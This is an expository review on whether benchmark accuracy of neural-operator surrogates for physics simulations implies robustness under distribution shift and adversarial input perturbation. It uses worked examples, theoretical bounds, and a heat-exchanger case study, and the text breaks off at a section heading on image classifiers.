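# Benchmark accuracy and robustness in machine-learned physics models

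## What a benchmark score measures and what robustness asks

A machine-learned physics model is a statistical model, usually a neural network, that predicts the behaviour of a physical system after training on examples of that behaviour. Such models now approximate programs that compute airflow and heat transfer or forecast the weather, as well as quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between atoms. They are attractive because they are faster than conventional programs, or solvers, which divide space into small cells and solve the governing equations over all of them. Rabeh, Krishnamurthy and Ganapathysubramanian (2025) note in *3D Neural Operator-Based Flow Surrogates around 3D geometries* that the amount of computation needed for three-dimensional flow limits real-time design work. A learned model that replaces a slower solver is called a surrogate model, or surrogate.

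Researchers usually publish a surrogate with its average error on examples held out of training, which normally come from the same source as the training data. Robustness concerns how the error changes when the inputs change, and how much we can infer about it from the published average is an open question.

### From solver to score

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) built surrogates for a heat exchanger, a rectangular channel with fluid flowing past a heated wall. The input is 102 numbers: the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet, and the heat flux (heat per unit of wall area) at 100 positions along the wall. The output is the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points in the channel.

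The surrogate is a neural operator, a network that maps an input function to an output function. *Learning 3D Hypersonic Flow with Physics-Enhanced Neural Fields* (2026) contrasts neural operators, which return the whole field at once, with neural fields, which predict one point at a time. In the common DeepONet design, one sub-network turns the inlet and wall conditions into a list of coefficients, and a second turns a position in the channel into a list of the same length. To predict the flow at that position, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant. Every position shares the same coefficients, so changing one input value can alter the predicted flow everywhere.

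For each of 1,546 solver runs, Roy and colleagues drew three numbers at random: an inlet speed between 4.0 and 5.0 metres per second, an inlet temperature between 263 and 323 kelvin, and a peak heat flux. The peak determines the 100 wall values through a fixed sine curve. Each run took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, whereas a trained neural operator takes milliseconds. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,236 runs to training and 310 to testing. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its predicted fields and the solver's. The score is the average error on the 310 test runs, which was between 1.3 and 1.5%, depending on which of four network designs they used.

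The random split scatters the test runs among the training runs. Since the inputs vary in only three underlying numbers, nearly every test run has close neighbours that the network has already fitted. The test error is therefore an in-distribution error, an average over held-out data from the same distribution as the training data, and it mostly measures interpolation.

The error itself is usually a relative L2 error, the size of the error field divided by the size of the reference field:

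relative L2 error = √(sum of squared errors) / √(sum of squared reference values)

If the solver gives a speed of 4 metres per second at each of four points, the reference field has size √(4 × 16) = 8. If the surrogate predicts 4.1, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.9, the error field has size √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2, and the relative error is 2.5%. A surrogate that is exact at three points and predicts 4.2 at the fourth also scores 2.5%. The ambiguity is greater on a mesh of 3,977 points. For a uniform field, an error of 1.5% could mean that the surrogate is off by 1.5% at every point, or that it is exact everywhere except at one point, where it is wrong by about 95%. Real error fields lie between these extremes, but an engineer who cares about one hot spot cannot determine the error there from the overall score. Rabeh and colleagues report one score for the whole field and another for the layer of fluid next to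 a solid surface.

### What must hold for a score to carry over

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use validity theory from psychological testing to set out what a benchmark score supports. Psychologists use this theory to distinguish a score on an intelligence test from the conclusions people draw from it, and they ask for separate grounds for each conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a predictive benchmark as a learning problem, a dataset with a fixed split, an error metric and a public ranking. It yields an empirical error, which is the average over the test cases. People first want to know the expected error, which is the average over unlimited new cases from the same population.

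Empirical error can be used to estimate expected error if the test data are independent of the model, which rules out training on them, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. Simulated data satisfy the second condition well because the experimenters set the distribution themselves, but the resulting population is narrow. For the heat exchanger, it consists of three uniform draws and a sine curve, and the 1.5% is an estimate for that population only.

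Using the score to predict performance on other data is a different inference, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation. It needs a separate assumption that performance stays similar across the other relevant problems and distributions. (They also require that a score on one metric be informative about scores on others.) The first three conditions do not support the assumption of similar performance. A million more test runs between 4.0 and 5.0 metres per second would give a very precise estimate of the expected error in that range but leave the error at 5.5 as uncertain as before.

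This assumption comes close to restating the conclusion, and the framework gives no shortcut to establishing it. The framework does show where the argument needs evidence. Support for extrapolation is mainly empirical, so somebody has to run the model on the other data. The framework also separates claims about absolute error from claims about rankings, since models may keep the same ranking on different data even if their scores get much worse.

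### Kinds of changed input

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete without details. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as the relative stability of a target under specified changes to a modifier, within a limited domain and up to a tolerance. For the heat exchanger, the target could be the error of the predicted flow, which must stay below 3% (the tolerance) as the inlet speed (the modifier) varies between 5.0 and 5.5 metres per second (the domain). A surrogate that meets this standard may still fail one about temperature.

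Two kinds of change recur in the literature. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by search within a stated limit (the perturbation budget), that is meant to make the model perform badly. Test conditions range roughly from mild to severe.

Random noise is the mildest test of robustness. To imitate sensor jitter, a tester can add small random errors to the 102 inputs and record how the output changes. These errors are not chosen to target the model's weaknesses.

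A new regime is a systematic shift in conditions, such as an inlet flow faster than any in training. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) construct such shifts for four industrial simulations by splitting the range of a dominant parameter into a source region for training and a target region for testing. They grade the shifts as easy, medium and hard. Because distance between input values can be a poor guide to difficulty, they also measure how distinguishable the solver's outputs are in the two regions, on a scale from 0 to 2. The hard shift for an electric motor scores 0.42 and the easy shift for hot-rolled metal scores 1.47, so the labels are of little use for comparing tasks. For flow around solid objects, Rabeh and colleagues compare a random split with one that trains on the lower 80% of the range of Reynolds numbers and tests on the rest. The Reynolds number expresses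 the strength of inertia relative to viscosity. *Efficient neural topology optimization via active learning for enhancing turbulent mass transfer* (2025) also tests interpolated and extrapolated inlet speeds separately.

Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, argues that researchers still evaluate learned equation solvers mainly by in-distribution error. Shikhman's protocol shifts physical parameters, boundary conditions, grid resolution and simulation length, and also adds small input perturbations. It summarizes the results with a degradation factor, the worst error under a given kind of stress divided by the ordinary test error. This ratio should be reported with the absolute errors, because a smaller factor does not always mean a smaller error under stress. A model whose error rises from 1% to 5% has a factor of five, while one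 whose error rises from 10% to 20% has a factor of two, but the first model's error under stress is still a quarter of the second's.

Rare real events are harder to classify, because they may belong to the training distribution and still barely affect the score. If a condition arises once in a thousand runs, a test set of 310 runs has a 73% chance of containing no instance of it. If the set contains one instance and the surrogate is wrong by 50% on it, the average error rises only from 1.5% to about 1.7%. Record-breaking heat and extreme wind are examples of such events, and they are often the reason people want a forecast.

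The most severe tests use inputs found by search. They concern the robust error, which is the model's worst error over all inputs within the perturbation budget, averaged over test cases. In physics the correct answer usually changes with the input too, so a large change in output need not be a mistake. *StablePDENet* (2026) compares a clean test set with perturbed ones, using perturbation limits of 0.05 and 0.10 and 40 steps of a gradient search. Roy and colleagues limit how many of the 102 inputs may change, from one to ten, and keep each new value within one standard deviation of its training average. An input changed this way can pass a range check on every sensor and still be unlike anything in training, because altering a single wall value puts a kink in a curve that was always a smooth sine in training.

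Within a given perturbation budget, the worst input by definition produces at least as much error as a random one. This ordering does not hold across different kinds of change, so a large shift in regime can produce more error than a tiny perturbation found by search. A search can also miss the worst input, so the error it finds is a lower bound on the true robust error.

### Who or what plays the adversary

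The obvious adversary is a person who alters the model's inputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this an evasion attack when the model is already deployed. The altered inputs, called adversarial examples, resemble the originals but change the prediction. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to submit queries. Roy and colleagues assume a black-box intruder who can corrupt sensor readings on their way to the surrogate.

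An optimiser can play the same part without anyone intending harm. Engineers often want the inverse of a prediction, namely the design that will produce a desired flow or temperature. With a fast surrogate they can search thousands of candidates, or follow the surrogate's gradients towards better ones. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, write out what goes wrong. Let F(a) be the true response to design a, G(a) the surrogate's prediction, u the desired response, and Δ(a) = F(a) − G(a) the surrogate's error. Then

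‖F(a) − u‖² = ‖G(a) − u‖² + 2⟨G(a) − u, Δ(a)⟩ + ‖Δ(a)‖²

The optimiser minimises only the first term on the right. If it drives that term to zero, the middle term also vanishes, and the real mismatch equals the surrogate's squared error at the chosen design. Nothing keeps that error small once the search leaves the training distribution. Yang and colleagues observe that gradient-based searches often leave it, in effect producing adversarial examples.

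Picking the design with the best predicted value causes part of the trouble by itself. Suppose a thousand designs are equally good and the surrogate's errors are normally distributed around zero. The design with the best prediction is then the one whose error favours it most, typically by about three standard deviations. *Diversity By Design* (2025) describes the same hazard for designs unlike the training data, which a surrogate may overrate. Both the intruder and the optimiser create an adversarial distribution shift, in which inputs are selected because the model does badly on them. An intruder who wants to stay hidden has to keep the changes small, while an optimiser can change the design as much as the engineer's constraints allow.

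### Three senses in which accuracy might imply robustness

People who say that an accurate model is, or is not, a robust one can mean three different things.

The strongest claim is a **guarantee** that any model with low in-distribution error also has low error under some stated change of input. Only a proof can establish this, and the proof holds only under its assumptions about the model and the physics. A single model with low in-distribution error but high error under the stated change refutes the guarantee.

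The second is a **correlation** across models: those with lower test error tend to have lower error under shift. A single counterexample does not refute this. Testing it requires many models of differing accuracy, evaluated on the same shifted tests. The four surrogates of Roy and colleagues could refute a guarantee, but their test errors, between 1.3 and 1.5%, are too similar to reveal a trend. Shikhman trained 750 models, but they are 50 repeats of each pairing of three network designs with five equations, so there are only three designs to compare on any one equation. Even a perfect correlation may be of little practical help. If three models have test errors of 1, 2 and 3% and errors under shift of 40, 50 and 60%, the most accurate model is the best choice, but its error under shift is still too large for it to be useful.

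The third sense is **sufficiency**, meaning that a particular model is robust enough for a particular use. A model can be sufficient without any guarantee, for instance where reliable controls keep a plant's inlet conditions well inside the training range. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, treat sufficiency as what validation should establish, and distinguish this from the usual machine-learning practice of checking a model on data that represent the training domain. Validation needs independent observations, an accuracy requirement based on the model's purpose, and an estimate of uncertainty where the application goes beyond the tests. In their example of a Greenland glacier, modellers can calibrate on measured surface speeds and validate on the ice's recent retreat, but they want to predict the glacier's mass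 in 2100, for which no data exist.

Which errors matter also depends on how the model is used. Jakeman and colleagues point out that a design model must be accurate along the path the optimiser takes, and a risk model across many conditions. A design search from a fixed dataset aims to pick out the best designs, so ranking them correctly matters more than predicting their exact values. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), which studies such searches, identifies a common assumption that a sufficiently low squared error on the available data will lead to good designs. But a surrogate with an average error of 1% can lead the engineer to choose the one bad design it greatly overrates, while a surrogate that overestimates every design by 10% still ranks them correctly.

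## What theory says a test score can and cannot bound

A benchmark score is an average over test inputs, and low in-distribution error does not guarantee low error after a small change of input. Suppose the true response is G = x1 and the model has learned F = x1 + 10·x2 (Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren's formula for design searches swaps the letters F and G). In the test data, both inputs vary around zero, x1 with a standard deviation of 1 and x2 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The error, 10·x2, has a typical size of 0.01, while the true answer has a typical size of 1, so the relative L2 error is about 1%. If x2 then rises by 0.1, the true answer does not change but the prediction rises by 1, making the error as large as a typical answer.

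A change of 0.1 in x2 is a hundred standard deviations, so a monitoring system that tracks x2 would catch it, but one that tracks only individual sensor readings could miss it. Suppose two neighbouring wall sensors read a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. Each reading has a standard deviation of about 1, and the two nearly always agree. If a rises by 0.2 while b stays the same, x1 and x2 both rise by 0.1, so the true answer rises by 0.1 and the prediction by 1.1. The error is about 1 again, although a has moved by only a fifth of its standard deviation. The heat exchanger of Roy and colleagues is an extreme case because the wall heat flux in the data never departs from a sine curve. A surrogate could therefore multiply such a departure by 10 or by 10,000 without affecting its test error.

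### Average error and worst error

Trained networks show the same gap even inside the range of their training data. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 random samples of a rapidly oscillating function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

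More data would narrow the gap, but a guarantee can require an impractically large amount. Berner and colleagues assume that the true function is a ReLU network (a common type, built from linear steps and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) and that the learner knows its size but not its weights. They show that the number of samples any training method would need to guarantee an error below a fixed limit at every input grows exponentially with the number of input variables. With 15 input variables, seven layers up to 45 units wide, weights no larger than 2 and an error limit of 1/1024, this number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The bound holds even if the method chooses each sample based on earlier ones. Guaranteeing a low mean squared error takes far fewer samples, since the number needed grows only polynomially with the number of input variables.

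Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, extend this kind of result to neural operators, including DeepONets and the widely used Fourier neural operator, which processes a field through its spatial frequencies. They consider operators that a network of modest size could approximate very well, and ask how fast the guaranteed error can fall as the number N of training examples grows. The guaranteed root-mean-square error over inputs cannot fall faster than 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many solver runs. The guaranteed worst error over a whole set of inputs does not fall like any power of 1/N, however small the power. They conclude that good networks exist but the samples contain too little information to identify them.

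These theorems give guarantees that hold for every function in a class, so the hardest function to learn determines the bound. The solution of a particular heat-flow problem may be far easier to learn. Berner and colleagues point out that m samples determine a polynomial in one variable exactly if its degree is known to be below m. Prior knowledge can therefore help where extra samples cannot. In the worked example, a physicist who knows that the response does not depend on x2 can remove the fault without running the solver again.

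Without such knowledge, training has to pick one of many models that fit equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) analyses this for a network with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and only the second layer is trained. When the network and dataset are very large, two networks with different random weights have indistinguishable test errors. Yet for either network, a particular small constant shift of the inputs roughly triples that network's squared error and leaves the other's almost unchanged. The harmful shift depends on the random weights drawn before training, so it cannot be identified from the test score.

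The same work gives an example using the standard differential-equation model of an epidemic, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Early case counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average duration of infection. A model with β = 0.2 per day and D = 10 days and one with β = 1.1 per day and D = 1 day both give growth of 0.1 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. However, the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 0.4%. Held-out case counts from the same early weeks would not distinguish them either.

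### What a test set does bound

A test set can bound how often a model fails. Suppose an engineer counts a prediction as a failure if its error exceeds 10%, and the model has no failures in n independent tests. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 310 tests, this limit is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, each requiring a solver run.

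The score also bounds the error under mild shifts. Let p(x) be the probability density of inputs in testing and q(x) the density in use. If no input becomes more than c times likelier, so that q(x) ≤ c·p(x) everywhere, then

average error in use = ∫ error(x)·q(x) dx ≤ c·∫ error(x)·p(x) dx = c × expected test error

Suppose a heat exchanger runs only between 4.8 and 5.0 metres per second, the top fifth of the range that Roy and colleagues sampled uniformly. Inputs in that fifth become five times as likely, so c = 5, and an expected error of 1.5% can rise to at most 7.5%. A failure rate is also an average, of ones and zeros, so a limit of 1% becomes 5%. The real figures will usually be lower, because the error reaches the bound only if it is zero at every speed below 4.8 metres per second.

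This argument gives no bound for inputs outside the training range. At 5.2 metres per second the testing density is zero, so no finite c satisfies the condition. The bound is nearly useless for the shift of x2 to 0.1 in the worked example, because test inputs that far out are so improbable that c would be extremely large.

Neither bound holds for inputs chosen by search, even inside the range. The 3/n rule assumes independent draws, but a search keeps going until it finds a failure. If the model fails on 1% of the input distribution, random testing finds one failure per hundred runs on average, while every successful search ends on one. The reweighting bound fails because a search can put all its weight on a few exact inputs that have essentially no probability under the testing distribution.

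*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) bounds how far a search must move an ordinary input to reach a failure, for a classifier whose inputs are strings of n bits, with every string equally likely. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, an adversary who may change about 1.17·√n bits of each string can raise the error rate to 50%, and about 2.34·√n bits raise it to 99%. With 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 bits, or 1.2% and 2.3% of the input. The result holds for every classifier and every task with this input distribution, because in a space of many dimensions most strings lie close to any set that contains 1% of them. Diochnos and colleagues caution that their theorem does not cover the distributions that generate images or sounds. It also does not cover the heat exchanger's three underlying numbers, where a failure region of 1% can sit in one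 corner, far from most inputs. It becomes more relevant when an attacker can alter the 102 inputs separately.

Test error gives a lower bound on robust error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write a classifier's robust error as the sum of its ordinary error and a boundary error, which counts inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary. Test error measures only the first term. A similar inequality holds for a surrogate, since leaving the input unchanged is always within the budget, so the worst-case error is at least as large as the ordinary error. A poor test score therefore rules out a low robust error, but robust error can still be high when the score is good.

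### When the correct answer changes too

A picture of a dog still shows a dog after a small change to its pixels, so the original label can serve as the reference for an image classifier. A surrogate usually needs a new reference answer when its input changes, because the correct output changes too. If the inlet flow speeds up, for example, the pressure in the channel should change, and a surrogate that predicts the old pressure is wrong.

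Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, separates three measures of the harm done by a perturbation d. The first two follow earlier work, and Sun introduces the third. With F for the model and G for the solver, they are

L1 = |F(x+d) − F(x)|, the change in the model's prediction

L2 = |F(x+d) − G(x)|, the gap between the new prediction and the old correct answer

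L3 = |F(x+d) − G(x+d)|, the gap between the new prediction and the new correct answer

Sun's L2 is unrelated to the "L2" in relative L2 error. L3 is a solver-referenced error because the model and solver both receive the perturbed input. The worked example in the table shows how much the measures can differ when x2 is raised from 0 to 0.1, using three pairings of truth and model.

| Truth G | Model F | Relative test error | L1 | L2 | L3 |
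|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 + 10·x2 | about 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 + 10·x2 | x1 + 10·x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 + 10·x2 | x1 | about 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The perfect model in the second row has the same L1 as the faulty one above it. The model in the last row ignores x2. Its L1 of zero makes it look completely robust, although it misses all of a real change. Training surrogates to keep L1 small would push them towards this failure wherever the true response is steep.

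Classifier research has close counterparts of all three measures. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish a changed prediction, a prediction that differs from the original input's label, and a prediction that differs from the perturbed input's own label. These definitions coincide if the classifier labels the original input correctly and small perturbations never change the true label. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the last for general use because it alone ensures that the perturbed input is misclassified. Image researchers seldom use it because perturbed images normally come without labels of their own, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains. In physics, by contrast, anyone who can run the solver can obtain the correct answer for a perturbed input.

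Computing L3 requires one solver run for every input checked, and for the heat exchanger a run takes most of an hour or longer. L2 takes less computation because it reuses the answer already computed for x. It differs from L3 by at most |G(x+d) − G(x)|, the change in the true answer, so it is a fair substitute where the physics barely responds to the perturbation. L3 is also affected by any error in the solver. A surrogate that matches a coarse solver perfectly has an L3 of zero but can still be wrong about the real channel.

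L2 is the right measure of harm in one situation, when an intruder corrupts a sensor reading. The fluid in the channel does not change, so the correct answer is still G(x), but the surrogate receives x + d. Given the same false reading, even the solver would be wrong by exactly |G(x+d) − G(x)|. L2 then measures the operator's total exposure to bad data, and L3 measures only the error the surrogate adds. An engineer can reduce L3 by improving the surrogate, but reducing the rest requires better sensors or cross-checks between them.

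### How fast the model and the solver separate

The growth of the solver-referenced error can be worked out for small perturbations. Let e = F(x) − G(x) be the error at the original input, as a list with one entry for each output. For a small change d,

F(x+d) ≈ F(x) + DF·d and G(x+d) ≈ G(x) + DG·d

Here DF is the model's derivative at x, a matrix that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input, and DG is the same matrix for the solver. Subtracting one line from the other gives a new error of about e + (DF − DG)·d. Half its squared size is

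½|e + (DF − DG)·d|² = ½|e|² + ⟨e, (DF − DG)·d⟩ + ½|(DF − DG)·d|²

where the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". For very small d the last term is negligible and the middle term gives the growth. It equals ⟨(DF − DG)\* e, d⟩, where the star denotes the transposed matrix, with rows and columns exchanged. Among all perturbations within the budget, the one that points in the direction of (DF − DG)\* e makes this term largest, and its value is then

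budget × |(DF − DG)\* e|

Sun calls the factor after the multiplication sign the Jacobian-error metric. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives. The formula gives how fast half the squared error grows, so the squared error grows twice as fast.

The gap between the surrogate's output and the solver's stays the same if both respond to the perturbation in the same way. Suppose a slightly faster inlet flow raises the true pressure at some point by 2 units, and the surrogate was exact beforehand. If its prediction also rises by 2, it is still exact. If the prediction rises by 5, it is 3 units too high, and if it doesn't change, it is 2 units too low. A surrogate that is robust in this sense can be very sensitive to its inputs, provided the solver is sensitive in the same way. Ordinary training compares only the outputs, so it constrains the surrogate's derivative mainly along directions in which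 the training inputs vary.

The first-order formula can underestimate error growth when the starting error is small, as it is for any surrogate with a good score. For example, the faulty model F = x1 + 10·x2, with truth G = x1, has an error of 0.01 at x2 = 0.001. DF − DG is (0, 10), so the metric is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. For a budget of 0.0001, the formula predicts that half the squared error grows by 0.00001, close to the true growth of 0.0000105. For a budget of 0.1, it predicts 0.01, but the true growth is 0.51. Nearly all of the difference comes from the squared term that the formula drops. At x2 = 0 the metric is zero, even though the slopes still differ by 10.

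Sun also considers the operator norm of DF − DG, which is the largest change in the error field per unit of perturbation, whatever the starting error. Sun prefers the Jacobian-error metric because it takes less computation and follows the results of small attacks more closely. In the example, however, the operator norm is 10 at every input, so it shows that the error is sensitive to perturbation even where the surrogate is exact. This suggests computing the operator norm as well when the surrogate is accurate and the perturbation budget is not tiny.

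### Does an accurate model inherit the sensitivity of the physics?

Roy and colleagues prove a theorem that they present as an impossibility result, according to which accuracy itself makes a neural operator vulnerable. Let s be the true operator's sensitivity to its most influential input, meaning the size of the change in the output field per unit change in that input. Suppose that in a neighbourhood of some input the surrogate matches the solver's outputs to within a, and the solver's derivatives to within K·a for some constant K. The second condition is a separate assumption, since a close match of outputs does not imply a close match of slopes. Then an adversary who may change an input by at most b can find a perturbation d such that

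|F(x+d) − F(x)| ≥ b·s − b·K·a − (terms of order b²)

If the derivatives nearly match, the surrogate's sensitivity to the most influential input is at least s − K·a. For small b, moving that input by b therefore changes the prediction by at least about b·(s − K·a). This bound tends to b·s as a shrinks towards zero, so better accuracy does not remove the response.

The mathematics is sound, but the left-hand side is L1, the change in the model's own prediction. Whether that change is an error depends on how the solver's answer changes. For F = G = x1 + 10·x2, the greatest sensitivity is 10, so a budget of 0.1 gives a lower bound of 1, and the prediction moves by exactly 1. The correct answer also moves by 1, so L3 is zero and the accurate model has inherited the right response to the changed input.

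The theorem's assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion for L3, the solver-referenced error. They require the surrogate to match the solver to within a at every input in the neighbourhood, including the perturbed ones. L3 is therefore at most a for any perturbation that stays inside the neighbourhood, and it goes to zero as a does. This guarantees robustness, but it depends on uniform accuracy, which an average over 310 test runs cannot establish.

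Which remedies help also depends on the choice of measure. Roy and colleagues list tighter limits on the inputs, a restricted set of possible outputs, training that evens out the sensitivities, and accepting lower accuracy. Tighter input limits help under any of the measures. Flattening the surrogate's response or giving up accuracy can reduce L1 while increasing L3, as in the last row of the table. The theorem is still a useful warning if the threat is a corrupted sensor. A surrogate that reproduces the physics faithfully responds to a false reading as strongly as the physical system would respond to a real change of the same size, and further training on clean data will not change that.

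There is evidence that the theorem's assumptions do not describe all the surrogates it was meant to explain. If the surrogates had all inherited the sensitivity of one heat exchanger, their sensitivities would agree. Roy and colleagues report that the overall size of the sensitivities differs by a factor of more than seven across their four designs, and that the effective number of inputs to which a surrogate responds ranges from about 1 to about 32, although all four have nearly the same test error. Two of the designs almost agree on both figures, so both could match the solver, but at least two of the four must have derivatives that differ substantially from the solver's. A large enough K would still formally satisfy the assumption, but b·K·a can then cancel most or all of b·s and leave the lower bound weak or empty. The disagreement among the designs points to mismatched slopes, which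 would produce genuine L3 errors. The attack experiments compare perturbed with clean predictions, so they do not show how much of the vulnerability comes from these mismatches. Measuring that would require solver runs at the perturbed inputs.

### What accuracy in the derivatives guarantees

Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, give a compact example of outputs that match while slopes do not. For inputs between −1 and 1, let the truth be x² and let a sequence of approximations be

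fₖ(x) = x² + sin(kπx)/k

The function fₖ(x) = x² + sin(kπx)/k approximates f(x) = x² with an error of at most 1/k, so the error approaches zero everywhere as k grows. The slope of fₖ is 2x + π·cos(kπx), which differs from the true slope by as much as π for every k. At k = 100, the error is at most 0.01 at every input, but the approximation has a small dip about every 0.02 along the whole interval. An optimiser that follows the slope downhill can stop in a dip near x = 0.9, where the true value is about 0.81, although the true minimum is 0 at x = 0.

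Even a bound on the worst error, then, does not make a surrogate safe for a gradient-based design search. Yao and colleagues prove what is sufficient. Suppose that the search stops at a design where the surrogate's objective is flat. The slope of the true objective there is at most a constant times

E0 + E1 + E0·E1

where E0 is the surrogate's output error at that design and E1 is its derivative error. The constant depends on the objective and on the size of the true response and its derivative at that design. If the true objective is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the same expression limits the distance between the design found and the best one, provided that the search stays in a region where the response is bounded.

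Accuracy in both outputs and derivatives also gives a simple bound on L3. If the derivatives of model and solver differ by at most η (in operator norm) everywhere within the budget, then

L3 ≤ |e| + budget × η

because the gap can grow by no more than η per unit of distance. In the worked example |e| is about 0.01, η is 10 and the budget is 0.1, so the bound is 1.01. With η at 0.1 it would be 0.02.

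Surrogates can learn derivatives directly. Yao and colleagues' method adds the derivative error to the output error in the training objective. Solvers can often provide the derivatives with little extra computation. In the worked example, a single derivative sample would reveal the faulty model's spurious coefficient of 10, which appears in the output data only as a 1% error. In tests on three equations, surrogates trained this way were more accurate than ordinary ones trained on the same number of examples.

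The guarantees depend on E0 and E1 at the design where the search ends, and nobody knows in advance which design that will be. The training objective again averages over the training distribution, now for derivatives as well as outputs, so a small value does not bound either error at a single chosen design or outside the training range. Yao and colleagues also prove that Fourier neural operators exist that match a smooth operator and its derivative to any desired accuracy throughout a compact set of inputs. The theorem does not show that training on a few thousand solver runs will find such a network, and the sampling results of Grohs and colleagues give little reason to assume it will.

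### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

In the results so far, accuracy does not guarantee robustness, but it does not harm it either. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification task and proves that high accuracy on it forces low robustness, even with unlimited data.

Each case in their task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of n further features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of these weak features is almost useless, but their average is very informative if n is large. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time. The adversary may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, which is small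 compared with the noise. Shifting each weak feature by that amount against the label changes its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features now all favor the wrong label.

The theorem bounds the robust accuracy of a classifier with an error rate of δ on clean data at 0.95/0.05 × δ = 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore gets at most 19% of cases right under attack. The first feature is misleading in 5% of clean cases, so a classifier that is wrong in only 1% of all cases must get at least four-fifths of the misleading ones right. It can do that only by relying on the weak features over the first one. The attack makes a case whose first feature was correct look exactly like a misleading case with the opposite label, so the classifier gets at least four-fifths of the cases whose first feature was correct wrong. A classifier that relies on the first feature alone scores 95% with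 or without the attack.

The result assumes that the first feature is imperfect, that the adversary is strong enough to reverse the weak features, and that the attack does not change the correct answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes the last assumption. By its definition, the attacked inputs are not proper adversarial examples, though it acknowledges that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. The numbers above support its objection. When the weak features average −0.03 and the first feature is +1, the odds are more than three million to one that an unaltered case with these features has the label −1, so −1 is the best prediction for the input the classifier received. L2 and L3 differ on the same question, whether to judge a prediction by the original input or the changed one.

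Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply on different grounds by asking whether real images resemble this task. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while attacks are usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 0.031. In all four datasets they examined, the separation was at least three times the attack limit, after they removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images from two of the datasets.

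They then prove that both goals are attainable when every pair of classes is at least 2r apart. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class stays correct when an input moves by less than r, because the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. This argument does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because its noise has no upper limit and the two classes can overlap.

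This reply shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for such data, but not how to obtain one. The construction needs the exact location of every class, including images that nobody has collected, but the measurements cover only finite datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their robustly trained networks lost some accuracy on clean images, which they attribute to current training methods. A robust network may also have to be very large. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that for some well-separated data that a simple linear rule classifies perfectly, a ReLU network must be exponentially large to achieve high robust accuracy.

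A deterministic solver gives one answer for each input, so a perfect surrogate has zero test error and zero L3, and there need not be a trade-off between them. A trade-off does appear under L2, when someone may tamper with the readings. If the truth is x1 + 10·x2, the exact model has no test error but is off by 1 when a false reading raises x2 by 0.1. A model that ignores x2 has a test error of about 1%, but the false reading doesn't affect it. An operator who distrusts the x2 sensor might reasonably choose the model that ignores x2, but a designer who plans to vary x2 needs the exact one.

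## What large comparisons of image classifiers found

Testing whether more accurate models tend to be more robust requires many models, and the largest collections are of image classifiers. An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, and its accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Most comparisons use CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger ones in a thousand classes.

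### Rebuilt test sets

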